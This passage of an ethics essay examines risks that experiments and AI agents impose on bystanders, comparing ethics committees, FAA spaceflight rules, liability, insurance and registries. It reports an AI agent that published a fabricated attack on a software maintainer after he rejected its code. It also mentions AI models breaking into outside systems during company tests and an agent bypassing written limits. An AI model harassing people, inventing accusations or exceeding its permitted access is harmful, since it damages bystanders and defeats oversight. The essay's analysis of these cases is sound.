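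The second reason is hard to answer, because more than half of the examples one workshop speaker presented would fall outside the committees' authority. But Hausman's case depends on some other body doing the work. At the workshop, 14 years after his article, he still thought committees would do it badly and saw no obvious alternative. Resnik warned that if committees didn't take it on, universities would leave it to lawyers and risk managers, who would block valuable research to protect the institution.

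As a compromise, Kimmelman proposed that a committee ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether another body, such as a biosafety committee, already manages that risk. If none does, the committee would have the researchers improve their own plan for managing it. This modest role would have suited the monkey liver case well. Nir Eyal, who had proposed infecting volunteers to test COVID vaccines, cautioned against building an elaborate system before anyone knows what it needs to do. He also pointed out that researchers can overprotect bystanders. For example, if they restart participants' HIV drugs too readily, they may never learn whether a cure works.

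All of these proposals assume that a committee sees the plan beforehand, but nobody reviews the plans of a person who experiments alone at home or gives an AI agent a task on the internet.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool for programmers that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He had agreed to review code from strangers, but not to take part in a stranger's experiment.

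Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun attacked him in February 2026 after he rejected its change to matplotlib. The project requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every submission, and its maintainers had set this task aside for new programmers. The agent searched through his past work, looked up personal information about him, and published a long post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, with invented details presented as fact. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

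Shambaugh could handle the post himself. He worried more about an employer asking a chatbot to assess his job application, and about people with secrets that an agent could find and threaten to reveal. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he estimated that a quarter of online commenters had already sided with the agent, especially if they had followed a link to its post rather than his reply. He has also written that an Ars Technica article about the dispute contained quotes that AI had made up.

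The person running the agent came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own reminders and blog about its work, and sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

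A file describing the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around an AI model's safety training.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and its long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, had good reason to play down their part, and could have invented the whole account.

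The operator is responsible in any of these cases. Ordering the attack would have been a deliberate wrong. If the agent acted alone, the operator was careless in giving it a place to publish, telling it to handle critics by itself and not reading what it wrote. Shambaugh argues that the difference matters little to victims, who suffer the same harm either way. But it matters for prevention, because a rule requiring approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person would help with a careless operator and not with a malicious one.

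The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual computer with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. This kind of isolation works well against risks to the operator, but it didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still reach the public internet.

### Contacts whose data an agent reads

Most people an agent puts at risk will never find out. Suppose a woman emails a friend about her miscarriage, and two years later the friend connects an agent to his inbox. He may have thought carefully about his own privacy, but the agent can now read her message, and an attacker who tricks the agent may be able to read it too. She couldn't have taken precautions, because the agent didn't exist when she sent the email.

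Researchers have met this problem with phones and wearable sensors, which also record people near the participant. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* calls these people "by-catch" and notes that an ethics committee may not consider their rights. One Latino participant worried that location tracking could create legal trouble for undocumented people travelling with him. At the OHRP workshop, the health researcher David Lounsbury proposed treating a third party as a research subject whenever the information about them is private and the researcher can readily identify them. The woman's email meets both conditions. If a university ran the friend's agent as a study, an ethics committee following Lounsbury's proposal would have to decide whether the study needed her consent. At home, it is up to her friend to keep the agent away from old personal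 messages.

AI companies have also exposed bystanders to risk. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems during the companies' tests. Anthropic described its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over one of these break-ins, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, claiming that it was foreseeable because OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

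### Why a ban on all unconsented risk fails

Steel (2026) argues in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that forbidding anyone to put another person at risk without their consent would be too restrictive. Almost every clinical trial affects outsiders, if only by making it harder to park near the hospital. Under such a rule, researchers would need the agreement of everyone affected, and any of them could stop the trial later by changing their mind. The rule would also forbid driving, since a driver puts every pedestrian they pass at a tiny risk of death.

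Staying at home wouldn't satisfy the rule either. Steel imagines someone in an upstairs flat who must either drive, which slightly endangers pedestrians, or stay in, which slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If both the pedestrians and the neighbour can say no, neither option is permitted. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), call this the problem of paralysis.

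The most obvious alternative is to allow a risk when its total benefits exceed its total harms. Hayenhjelm and Wolff point out that this has the familiar faults of utilitarianism, because it ignores who gains and who loses. If a million people each saved an hour by leaving their agents unsupervised, the rule could permit this even if it ruined a few strangers' reputations.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick couldn't find a principled way to decide how small a chance of violating someone's rights must be before it is acceptable. He considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate their victims, but saw that people would then live in fear, and that nobody can compensate the dead. He concluded that a community may ban especially dangerous activities if it compensates those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as a person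 with epilepsy who may not drive.

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. This right can be overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. Driving can pass this test, because most pedestrians also depend on cars, buses or deliveries. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have failed it. Shambaugh thinks agents may one day greatly improve software, but at the time they were mainly sending maintainers more bad code to review. The operator was anonymous and had isolated the agent, so other people bore almost all the risk.

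Steel gives the decision to the community as a whole. No single pedestrian may forbid driving, but a community can decide how people may drive, and in a democracy it does so through law. On this view, researchers who follow the law of a legitimate state already have the community's permission. This works well for driving, which legislators have regulated for over a century, but it is less convincing for a technology that is a few weeks old, as OpenClaw was when its agent attacked Shambaugh. Lawmakers can hardly have decided to allow something they haven't yet considered. Steel accepts that permission can be more or less democratic, and that consulting the public is most valuable where ordinary politics works badly.

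Hansson's test is the most useful guide for individual volunteers, who can ask whether the people they put at risk share in the benefits and whether they themselves would accept the same risk from those people. Steel's answer is better for setting rules for everyone, because risks that seem trivial to each volunteer can add up.

### A small risk multiplied by a million users

Suppose a million people use a new AI agent, and each user has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that it will seriously harm a stranger. These figures are invented. The expected number of victims is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000, or 100 a year. In a country of 300 million people, the same risk looks very different depending on who is asking:

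| Point of view | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| One user | 1 in 10,000 of harming a stranger |
| One stranger | 1 in 3 million of being harmed |
| The public | About 100 people harmed |

Each user can truthfully say that their agent will almost certainly hurt nobody, and the risk to any one stranger is so small that it would probably count as minimal under the research rules. Yet about 100 people will be seriously hurt every year, and about 1,000 over ten years. A regulator has to look at the last row of the table because nobody else is in a position to. If a safeguard costing $2 a year for each user halved the risk, it would cost $2 million a year and prevent about 50 serious harms, or $40,000 for each harm prevented. That could easily be worth requiring, even though no single user would notice the difference.

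The calculation assumes that the harms happen independently. If they do, the number of victims will be close to 100 in most years, and society can plan for it. But many agents run on the same few AI models. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a shared flaw makes each of the one million agents harm a different stranger in the same week. The expected number of victims is still 100 a year, but most lifetimes would pass with none, and then a million people would be harmed at once. Hospitals, courts and insurers that can deal with 100 victims a year couldn't deal with that, so two risks with the same average may call for very different precautions.

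### Nobody can volunteer for the public

At the extreme, some risks could kill a large part of humanity. A person may sincerely accept such a risk for the sake of a cure or a scientific breakthrough, but can consent only for themselves. If a thousand volunteers sign a form, everyone else is still exposed without having consented. Likewise, when researchers injected themselves with early polio vaccines, they did not consent on behalf of the children who received them.

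The difficulty remains even when the probability is tiny. If a private experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. No ethics committee would approve a trial expected to kill 8,000 people who had never heard of it. The experimenter also couldn't offer Nozick's compensation, because no one would survive to receive it. Under Hansson's test, the experimenter would have to show that the benefits reach the people at risk on fair terms, which is hard to do for the whole world.

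The claim that nobody can volunteer on the public's behalf therefore holds for private people and companies. But forbidding every catastrophic risk, however small, would bring back the problem of paralysis, since refusing a technology can also lead to deaths. The surgeons who transplanted the monkey liver ran a small risk of starting an epidemic, and the alternative was to let their patient die. Somebody with public authority has to weigh such cases, and a government that answers to voters has a better claim to do it than a surgeon or a company.

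Steel's argument works inside a democratic state, where the people at risk can vote out those who allowed it, but an epidemic or a runaway AI system wouldn't stop at the border. People in other countries never voted for the government that took the risk, and Hausman notes that legitimate authorities in different countries may disagree about which research to permit. So one country's approval, roughly like a volunteer's signature, falls short of the public's consent, though it comes closer than the signature does. An agreement between governments would come closer still.

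### Assumption of risk in law

In tort law, under a defence called assumption of risk, someone who knowingly and voluntarily took a risk can't recover damages for the resulting harm. American courts first recognised this defence in 1842. *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stein, 2022) examines how it might apply to AI. The defendant must prove both that the injured person knew about the risk and that they chose to take it.

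Early users of AI are eager to try new products, so their choice is easy to prove, but few of them understand the risks. Stein warns that if courts read the defence broadly, most injured users could lose their claims, because a company could argue that everyone knows new technology is risky. If courts read it narrowly, almost no company could use it, because companies would have to show that an ordinary person understood a system that even experts find opaque. She suggests borrowing from the rules on informed consent, which already deal with people who accept risks they only partly understand.

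Courts in many US states no longer treat most assumptions of risk as a complete bar to recovery, and instead divide the loss according to fault. If an agent emptied a user's account of $10,000, and a jury found the user 30% to blame for ignoring a clear warning, he would recover $7,000. Under the old rule he would have recovered nothing. Courts treat signed waivers separately, and some still enforce them.

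The defence depends on what the injured person knew and chose, so it can't be used against a bystander who neither knew of the risk nor chose to take it. The agent's operator accepted the risks of OpenClaw, but that would not weaken Shambaugh's case in court. Stein's examples of AI lawsuits include one over a pedestrian killed by a Tesla on Autopilot and another brought by a motorcyclist injured by a self-driving car. A company might prove that its own customer had accepted the risk of riding in such a car, but that would not defeat claims by other people on the road.

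Some waivers are worded to cover people who may not have seen them. Stein cites a form for a 2020 Trump campaign rally, which stated that "you and any guests voluntarily assume all risks" of catching COVID. A guest who never saw the form had not knowingly accepted those risks, and neither had a neighbour whom the guest later infected. Similarly, the MIT licence that comes with OpenClaw does not show that Shambaugh accepted any risk, since he did not have to agree to it before the agent attacked him.

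### Making volunteers or suppliers pay

An operator can't use a waiver to defend against a bystander's lawsuit, but the bystander still has to prove the case. In the US, a private person who sues for defamation generally has to show that a false statement of fact harmed their reputation and that the publisher was at least careless. The operator's refusal to read the agent's posts looks like good evidence of carelessness, but much of the attack on Shambaugh was opinion, such as the claim that he was insecure. He would also have to find the operator first. Anyone can run an OpenClaw agent without registering it, and he saw no way to trace one to its owner. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh found some clues to their identity but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

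The supplier may be easier to find and better able to pay. Jenkins and colleagues note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it protects bystanders as well as buyers. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose reputation was harmed. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, which may include much of the software hobbyists use to run agents.

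Even where the law lets bystanders sue suppliers, it may be unclear which supplier is to blame, since an agent's model, software and add-ons often come from different makers. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Detailed logs would help to establish who caused what, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that logs also put privacy at risk. An agent's log might contain the email about a miscarriage that a bystander wanted to keep private. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving courts and regulators access to different parts of a log according to what each needs to know.

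It seems fair to divide the cost of the damage according to who controlled what. The user decides which accounts the agent can reach and whether anyone reads its posts, while the supplier chooses the default settings and knows about past accidents. A supplier that makes unsupervised publishing the default should pay for more of the damage than one whose user had to turn off a warning to allow it.

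Compulsory insurance could ensure that there is money to compensate victims. Most countries already require drivers to insure against injuring other people, partly because a careless driver may be unable to pay. In the invented example of a million agent users, suppose that each of the 100 yearly harms costs the victim $50,000. Covering them all would take $5 million a year, or $5 per user, before the insurer's costs. The $2 safeguard that halved the risk would then save each user $2.50, so users would have a reason to buy it even if no regulator required it. Insurers could also charge more for agents that publish or spend money without approval. Compulsory insurance would suit a liberal better than a ban, since volunteers could still take the risk if they paid for the harm to others.

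But drivers have licence plates, and police can check whether a car is insured. An agent run by an anonymous person on a home computer has nothing similar, so those most likely to cause harm could easily go without cover. Insurers also need records of past accidents to set a price, and there are few for new technology. Insurance spreads losses among people who mostly haven't suffered one, so it fails when a shared flaw harms a million people in a week. At $50,000 each, that would cost $50 billion, or 10,000 times the users' premiums for the year. Insurance offers very little protection against harm on that scale, so bystanders have to rely on somebody checking the risk before anyone takes it.

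## Ways to oversee voluntary risk

Someone who checks a risk in advance could look at the danger to bystanders, at how well the volunteer understands the plan, or at what will happen to the volunteer afterwards. Governments and companies have tried or proposed five main designs, and each concentrates on a different part of the problem:

| Design | What someone checks | Who runs it | Main cost | How it fails |
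|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Risk, benefit and consent, before the study starts | A committee at a university or hospital, or one that a company pays | Delay | Overprotects in small matters and loses its power when the study ends |
| Regulator that seldom refuses | The plan for one person, against confidential safety data | A government agency | Paperwork and a few days | Has little to add when nobody has data |
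| Public-protection rules with consent | Danger to bystanders, and what the seller must disclose | A government agency | Technical analysis by the seller | Volunteers may not understand, and some public risks defy calculation |
| Company vetting | Who the user is and what they want to do | The supplier | Lost privacy, and exclusion without appeal | The supplier profits from saying yes, and users can go elsewhere |
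| Registry and after-care duties | What happened to people afterwards | A government agency or independent body | Reporting, and money set aside | Comes too late for the first people harmed |

### Ethics committees and the Mudd Code

An ethics committee can provide the most thorough oversight, because it weighs the risk, reads the consent form and can send the whole plan back. Some researchers think committees now do far too much. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) argues that American committees have entered an era of "Hyper-Protectionism", in which they try to eliminate all risk and all possible criticism of their universities.

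Critics' best examples of overcautious research ethics committees involve very little danger. In 2006 Evan Morris, a brain-imaging researcher at Indiana University, wanted to be a healthy volunteer in his own study of alcohol, with his students watching. The committee asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the plan only after the semester had ended. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist, wanted to examine some students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip, to find out whether it had permanently altered their nerves. They would be on campus only briefly, and she never got approval. Mason also studied Kim, a law graduate who can't feel touch or pain and who wanted the researchers to use her name in their publications. A committee insisted on calling her "AA", which was hard paternalism, because the choice was hers to make.

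Morris and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Levari and colleagues gave mock committees a series of invented proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell, the committees kept objecting to the same percentage of proposals. If real committees behave this way, they will object just as often when research becomes more ethical.

Morris and colleagues propose the Mudd Code, ten principles for research review committees. The code makes the volunteer's autonomy "paramount". Committees would record their meetings and open them to the public, sign their comments, publish yearly statistics on their own performance and finish each review in about three weeks. They could make only demands that they justified by autonomy, beneficence or justice, the three principles of the Belmont Report, the 1970s statement behind the US research rules. Studies no riskier than daily life would get expedited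 review. Committees would not judge science that other experts had already reviewed, and each would include an advocate for the value of the research. Morris and colleagues also support self-experiments and challenge trials, citing a count of more than 15,000 people who took part in challenge trials from 1980 to 2021 with no recorded deaths.

The procedural reforms are easy to accept, and faster reviews would also help patients. But researchers who lost time to a committee chose these examples, and the harms that committees prevent leave no record. The cases show that some reviews are absurd, but they can't show that the whole system does more harm than good.

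Parts of the code also work badly when the danger is serious. A committee that deferred as far as possible to informed volunteers would find it hard to refuse Segal and Wendler's ten people, each willing to run a 50% risk of death. To decide whether a study is worth a 1% risk of death, a committee must judge what the study might discover. A grant panel that praised the science may never have asked whether it was worth that risk. The code would also limit committees to considering risks to research subjects, which leaves out risks to others, such as the partners of participants in HIV cure studies.

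Saver and Saver, writing about brain implants, share the worry that heavy rules deter useful research. But a committee that takes a semester to review a harmless brain scan can still approve an implant that nobody has promised to maintain. Sorting studies by how severe and permanent their harms could be would correct both mistakes better than making every review lighter.

### A regulator that seldom refuses

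The FDA approves about 99% of requests to treat a single patient through expanded access, but its review can be more than a formality. A reviewer can lower a dose or add a blood test because of something that went wrong in another patient. To judge this kind of oversight, one would need to know how often reviewers change a plan and whether the changes help, and the refusal rate is weak evidence of either.

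This kind of review works only if the reviewer knows something the applicant doesn't and the number of requests stays manageable. If a million people each had to ask an official before using an AI agent, and each request took an hour, the reviews would occupy about 500 full-time staff for a year. Most of those officials would know no more about agents than the users do.

Software can do a similar job much faster. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's automated check allowed nearly all ordinary actions and blocked most dangerous commands. But Anthropic runs this check and also wants people to use the agent, whereas the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews.

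### Spaceflight: a limit for the public and a warning for passengers

Commercial spaceflight in the United States is a clear example of a system that protects the public but relies on informed consent for participants. Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin have taken tourists on brief trips to space, and SpaceX has taken them to the International Space Station. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, requires a company to show that it can launch without endangering the public, but not that the flight is safe for its passengers.

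In *Safety Requirements*, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the FAA limits a launch's expected casualties, the average number of people it would kill or seriously injure if repeated many times. For the public as a whole, the limit is one casualty per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million per launch, while each worker at a neighbouring launch operation may face a risk of up to one in 100,000. The same limits apply separately to a return from orbit.

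A company works out the figure by combining the chance of each failure with the harm it would do on the ground. In an invented example, a rocket fails on one flight in 20, and a failure would injure an average of 0.001 people because the debris would almost certainly fall into the sea. The expected number of casualties is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, which is half the limit. The rocket could meet the public limit even though it would be very dangerous to ride in. The company could also lower the figure by choosing a route over emptier water, without making the passengers any safer.

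Average risk can be low even when a rare disaster is possible, so the FAA has a separate requirement for high consequence events, such as an accident that could injure many people at once. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) lists three ways a company can meet it. The company can plan to end a flight deliberately if the rocket goes off course, show that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough. A similar rule would suit AI agents, because a shared flaw could make many of them fail at once.

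The FAA's main limit would be harder to copy for AI agents. It is tolerable for rockets because launches are few. If companies launched 200 times a year, always at the limit, they would cause about one casualty every 50 years. In the earlier invented example, a million agent users each ran a risk of the same size, which led to about 100 victims a year. To provide the same protection from agents, a regulator would have to limit the combined risk from all users.

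#### What passengers must hear

The consent rules are in the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006). Before a company takes payment for a passenger or agrees to fly them, it must give them the following in writing, in terms that need no special training:

- every known hazard that could kill, seriously injure or disable them
- a warning that there are also unknown hazards
- a statement that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people
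- the number of people who have flown in space, and how many died or suffered serious injuries
- the number of launches and returns with people on board, and how many ended in catastrophe
- the record of the company's own vehicle, including whether it took action after accidents

The passenger must then have a chance to ask questions aloud, and must sign and date a form that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are going voluntarily. The company must flight-test the vehicle before carrying passengers, and train them to respond to smoke, fire and loss of cabin pressure, and to exit in an emergency. Passengers waive claims against the US government.

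In some respects these rules are better than ordinary medical consent. Passengers see actual death counts, and the statement about certification corrects the natural assumption that a licensed rocket is safe. The FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, a new draft guidance document, adds that nobody under 18 can consent and that a company can't leave the explanation to a third party. The company should also update passengers if the safety record worsens before launch.

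Under the same draft, a company needs to describe hazards only "at a general system level", partly to protect trade secrets and comply with export controls. If it knows of a danger in an engine's turbopump, it can tell passengers that the propulsion system has a hazard and describe the risk as catastrophic. The passengers learn that they could die, which they already knew, but not whether the company has a particular reason to worry. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, passengers would reasonably expect to hear about a fault that keeps recurring in one pump. The FAA recommends, but doesn't require, that a company tell passengers when it accepts more risk than its own standards normally allow.

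A company also doesn't have to show the FAA its consent documents to get a licence, although the agency can check compliance later. Nobody tests whether passengers have understood. The law firm Procido argues in *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind*, published on the legal site Mondaq, that the rules fall dangerously short, especially on health effects that may appear months or years after the trip.

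#### The moratorium

Congress has barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft since 2004. Lawmakers meant this "learning period" to last eight years, so that a new industry could develop without heavy regulation, but they have extended it several times. As of 17 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), it runs until 1 January 2028, which would make it three times as long as planned. The FAA gives the same date on its *Human Space Flight* page.

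The FAA can act sooner against a design feature or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. It can also set rules for the crew, because it regards them as part of the system that protects the public. One odd result is that the rules require reserve oxygen for the flight crew but not for tourists, although a company must keep the air breathable throughout the cabin.

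No commercial spaceflight has killed a tourist, though a pilot died in a Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, none had killed a member of the public by May 2025 either. This record is weak evidence about the danger to passengers, because a vehicle with a 1% chance of a fatal accident on each flight would have a 60% chance of completing 50 flights without one.

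Companies want to keep the moratorium. In April 2025 an industry committee advising the FAA saw no urgent need for new rules while the business was at an early stage. In 2023 the research organisation RAND had recommended letting the moratorium expire, and the FAA had told Congress that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework. Industry groups are still writing voluntary standards, and critics think each extension gives them less reason to hurry. Even if Congress lets the moratorium lapse, rules will take time. In 2024 the FAA expected to need until about April 2028 to bring final rules into effect, assuming no further extension, but Congress then extended the moratorium.

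A liberal has a good case for not interfering with space tourists. They aren't ill or desperate, nobody has told them the flight is a treatment, and they can stay at home without harming their health. But the seller knows far more than they do about the vehicle, so a liberal should still want companies to disclose specific faults. The critics are also right that a learning period needs some test of whether enough has been learned. The FAA has acknowledged that its indicators of readiness have no specific, measurable metrics, so Congress could keep extending the period without anyone being able to show that it had served its purpose.

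The FAA's latest proposals concern the public, not passengers. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that the agency published them on 9 November and is accepting comments until 9 December. The first would let companies skip a casualty calculation for a vehicle that falls from orbit uncontrolled, if they show that it would break up enough to make multiple casualties unlikely. The second would let them switch off the ability to end a flight for one phase of the flight and restore it later. The third would clarify a calculation that some applicants have misread. The FAA also corrected some errors in its existing regulations the same day, which it says changes no one's obligations. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

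### Singapore's advice on OpenClaw

Nobody sets a public-risk limit for AI agents, and governments have so far relied partly on advice. In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, guidance for people and companies that want to try the AI agent. It warns that OpenClaw can read any file the user can unless the user isolates it. By late April a public database listed more than 400 security flaws in the software, over ten of them critical.

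IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and not to install it on their main computer. It recommends several agents with narrow jobs over one that can do everything. A person should approve any irreversible action, and a control outside the agent should enforce this, because an agent can forget or bypass a written instruction, as Summer Yue's did. IMDA also suggests testing the limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden and checking that it fails.

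IMDA accepts that giving an assistant more access makes it both more useful and more dangerous, and wants people to take on that risk through "an intentional decision", not because they overlooked the default settings. This is a good account of consent at setup, the stage that matters most. But the guidance is voluntary, and much of it is too technical for ordinary users. They would have to know, for example, that a standard software container may not isolate an agent well enough. The people who can follow all of the guidance probably need it least. If careless defaults are the problem, developers could fix them once for everyone.

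### When the company decides who gets access

AI companies also restrict some uses of their strongest models to people they have vetted. In 2025 OpenAI opened a special-access programme for life-science researchers whose legitimate work its biological safeguards might otherwise block. In February 2026 it announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work that its safeguards could interrupt. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

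These programmes let a company release a powerful tool in stages and stop if something goes wrong. They mainly protect other people from the user. An identity check can deter a criminal, but it doesn't show whether an honest user understands the risk to their own accounts. The company also writes the criteria, and a researcher it rejects may have nowhere to appeal. Neuralink's months of interviews and tests did more to protect the volunteer.

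Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose giving part of this job to an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the user only approves consequential actions or helps when the agent gets stuck. At the fifth, the user can only watch and press an emergency stop. A developer would submit its agent with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level, and the outside body would test the agent and certify it for that level.

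A certificate would show buyers how much an agent can do without them, and limiting autonomy may be easier than proving safety. Feng and colleagues recognise that users asked to approve an agent's actions may accept everything without scrutiny, as Anthropic's testers mostly did, so a certificate for that level of autonomy would guarantee less oversight than it appears to. The developer would also have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the agent's setting, but OpenClaw users change all of these themselves. The operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between several companies' models, so no certificate would have stayed accurate for long.

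### Registries, after-care and UNESCO's recommendation

Even a careful committee can miss a harm that takes ten years to appear. Saver and Saver propose a compulsory registry for brain implants, where the public could look up all reported injuries and recalls. They would also require doctors to report unexpected harm to the FDA. The registry needs to be compulsory because very few expanded access programmes posted results when doing so was voluntary.

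A registry also has to record how many people used the product, because ten infections among 30 implants is a much higher rate than ten among 3,000. The spaceflight rules do this well, requiring companies to tell passengers the number of flights along with the number of accidents. Registries for AI agents are further behind. The database IMDA cites lists software flaws, but it can't show how many users lost money because of them.

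A registry records harms but doesn't repair them, so it also needs after-care duties, such as the escrowed funds that Saver and Saver propose.

Devices that read brain signals can also reveal things about their users, a risk that injury reports would miss. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It covers consumer headsets as well as implants, calls for explicit consent and full transparency, and asks governments to protect mental privacy. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against employers using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity.

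The warning about employers addresses a weakness in consent: a worker may not feel free to refuse a headset. The advice about young people also fits the liberal argument, which covers only competent adults. But UNESCO's recommendation isn't binding, and each government decides how to carry it out. The United States, where Neuralink is based, announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

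### Three cases

The designs lead to different decisions for a person with ALS who wants a brain implant, a user who wants to give an AI agent access to a bank account, and a healthy person who wants to edit their own genes at home.

| Design | ALS and an implant | An agent and a bank account | Gene editing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Allows a sound trial, but may ignore after-care | Can't handle the numbers | Never sees the plan |
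| Regulator that seldom refuses | Can help someone whom the trial excludes | Works only as software | Would probably object, without being able to stop it |
| Public-protection rules with consent | Allows it too easily | Allows it, even if the user hasn't understood | Allows it if the edit can't spread |
| Company vetting | Chooses people who suit the company | Checks identity, not understanding | Reaches only the suppliers |
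| Registry and after-care duties | Protects her later, not during surgery | Finds common flaws after some users lose money | Depends on people reporting themselves |

Ethics review suits the person with ALS best. A committee can require a careful consent process and a funded exit plan and still let her say yes. But it fails her if it takes so long that she loses the ability to take part, or if it treats her illness as proof that she can't decide. If the trial excludes her, a regulator with data from several companies' trials could consider her case individually. But the regulator may know little, because so few people have had this kind of implant, and although a regulator can decide on a drug in four days, deciding that quickly on brain surgery would be hasty.

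The spaceflight model would be wrong for her. She would keep the device for the rest of her life and depend on the company to maintain it, whereas a tourist on a short flight is home the same day. Signing a list of hazards wouldn't secure that support. She is also more likely than a tourist to mistake an experiment for a treatment. Leaving the choice to the company would be no better, because it might turn her away to protect its results or accept her because it needs a participant.

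For the bank account, limits matter more than permission. Nobody could review every user, and most users would click through a consent screen without reading it. A separate account holding $100 caps the loss whether or not the user has read the warnings. A bank could offer such accounts and require its own confirmation for larger payments, which would keep the control out of the agent's reach, as IMDA advises.

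A rule that protects the public and leaves the rest to consent correctly allows the user to go ahead if the account and the money are theirs alone. It gives the wrong result for a joint account, because the other holder hasn't agreed. The rule is also hard to apply if an attacker could take over the agent and use the account to defraud strangers, since nobody has the data to calculate that risk as the FAA does for falling debris. Company vetting would approve this user, because an honest person with valid identification passes. It wouldn't cover OpenClaw, which anyone can download.

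Ethics committees and drug regulators are worst at handling cases like Jo Zayner's injection. They would weigh the danger against a doubtful benefit and probably refuse permission, although Zayner bore almost all the risk herself. They also couldn't enforce the refusal in a private home.

The public-protection approach uses a better test, which is whether the edit could pass to anyone else. An injection that alters some cells in one arm almost certainly couldn't, but a home-made virus that copies itself might, and so might a change to eggs or sperm that children could inherit. The weakness is that the person making the edit may be the only one who has any idea which kind it is, and may be wrong. Companies that sell DNA can partly make up for this by screening orders for dangerous sequences, which doesn't require anyone to judge the buyer's reasons.

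Later amateurs are still at risk, because they may have read about a success and never heard of a failure. An anonymous registry could help, but only if people could report bad results without fear of punishment, and it would miss anyone who died before reporting.
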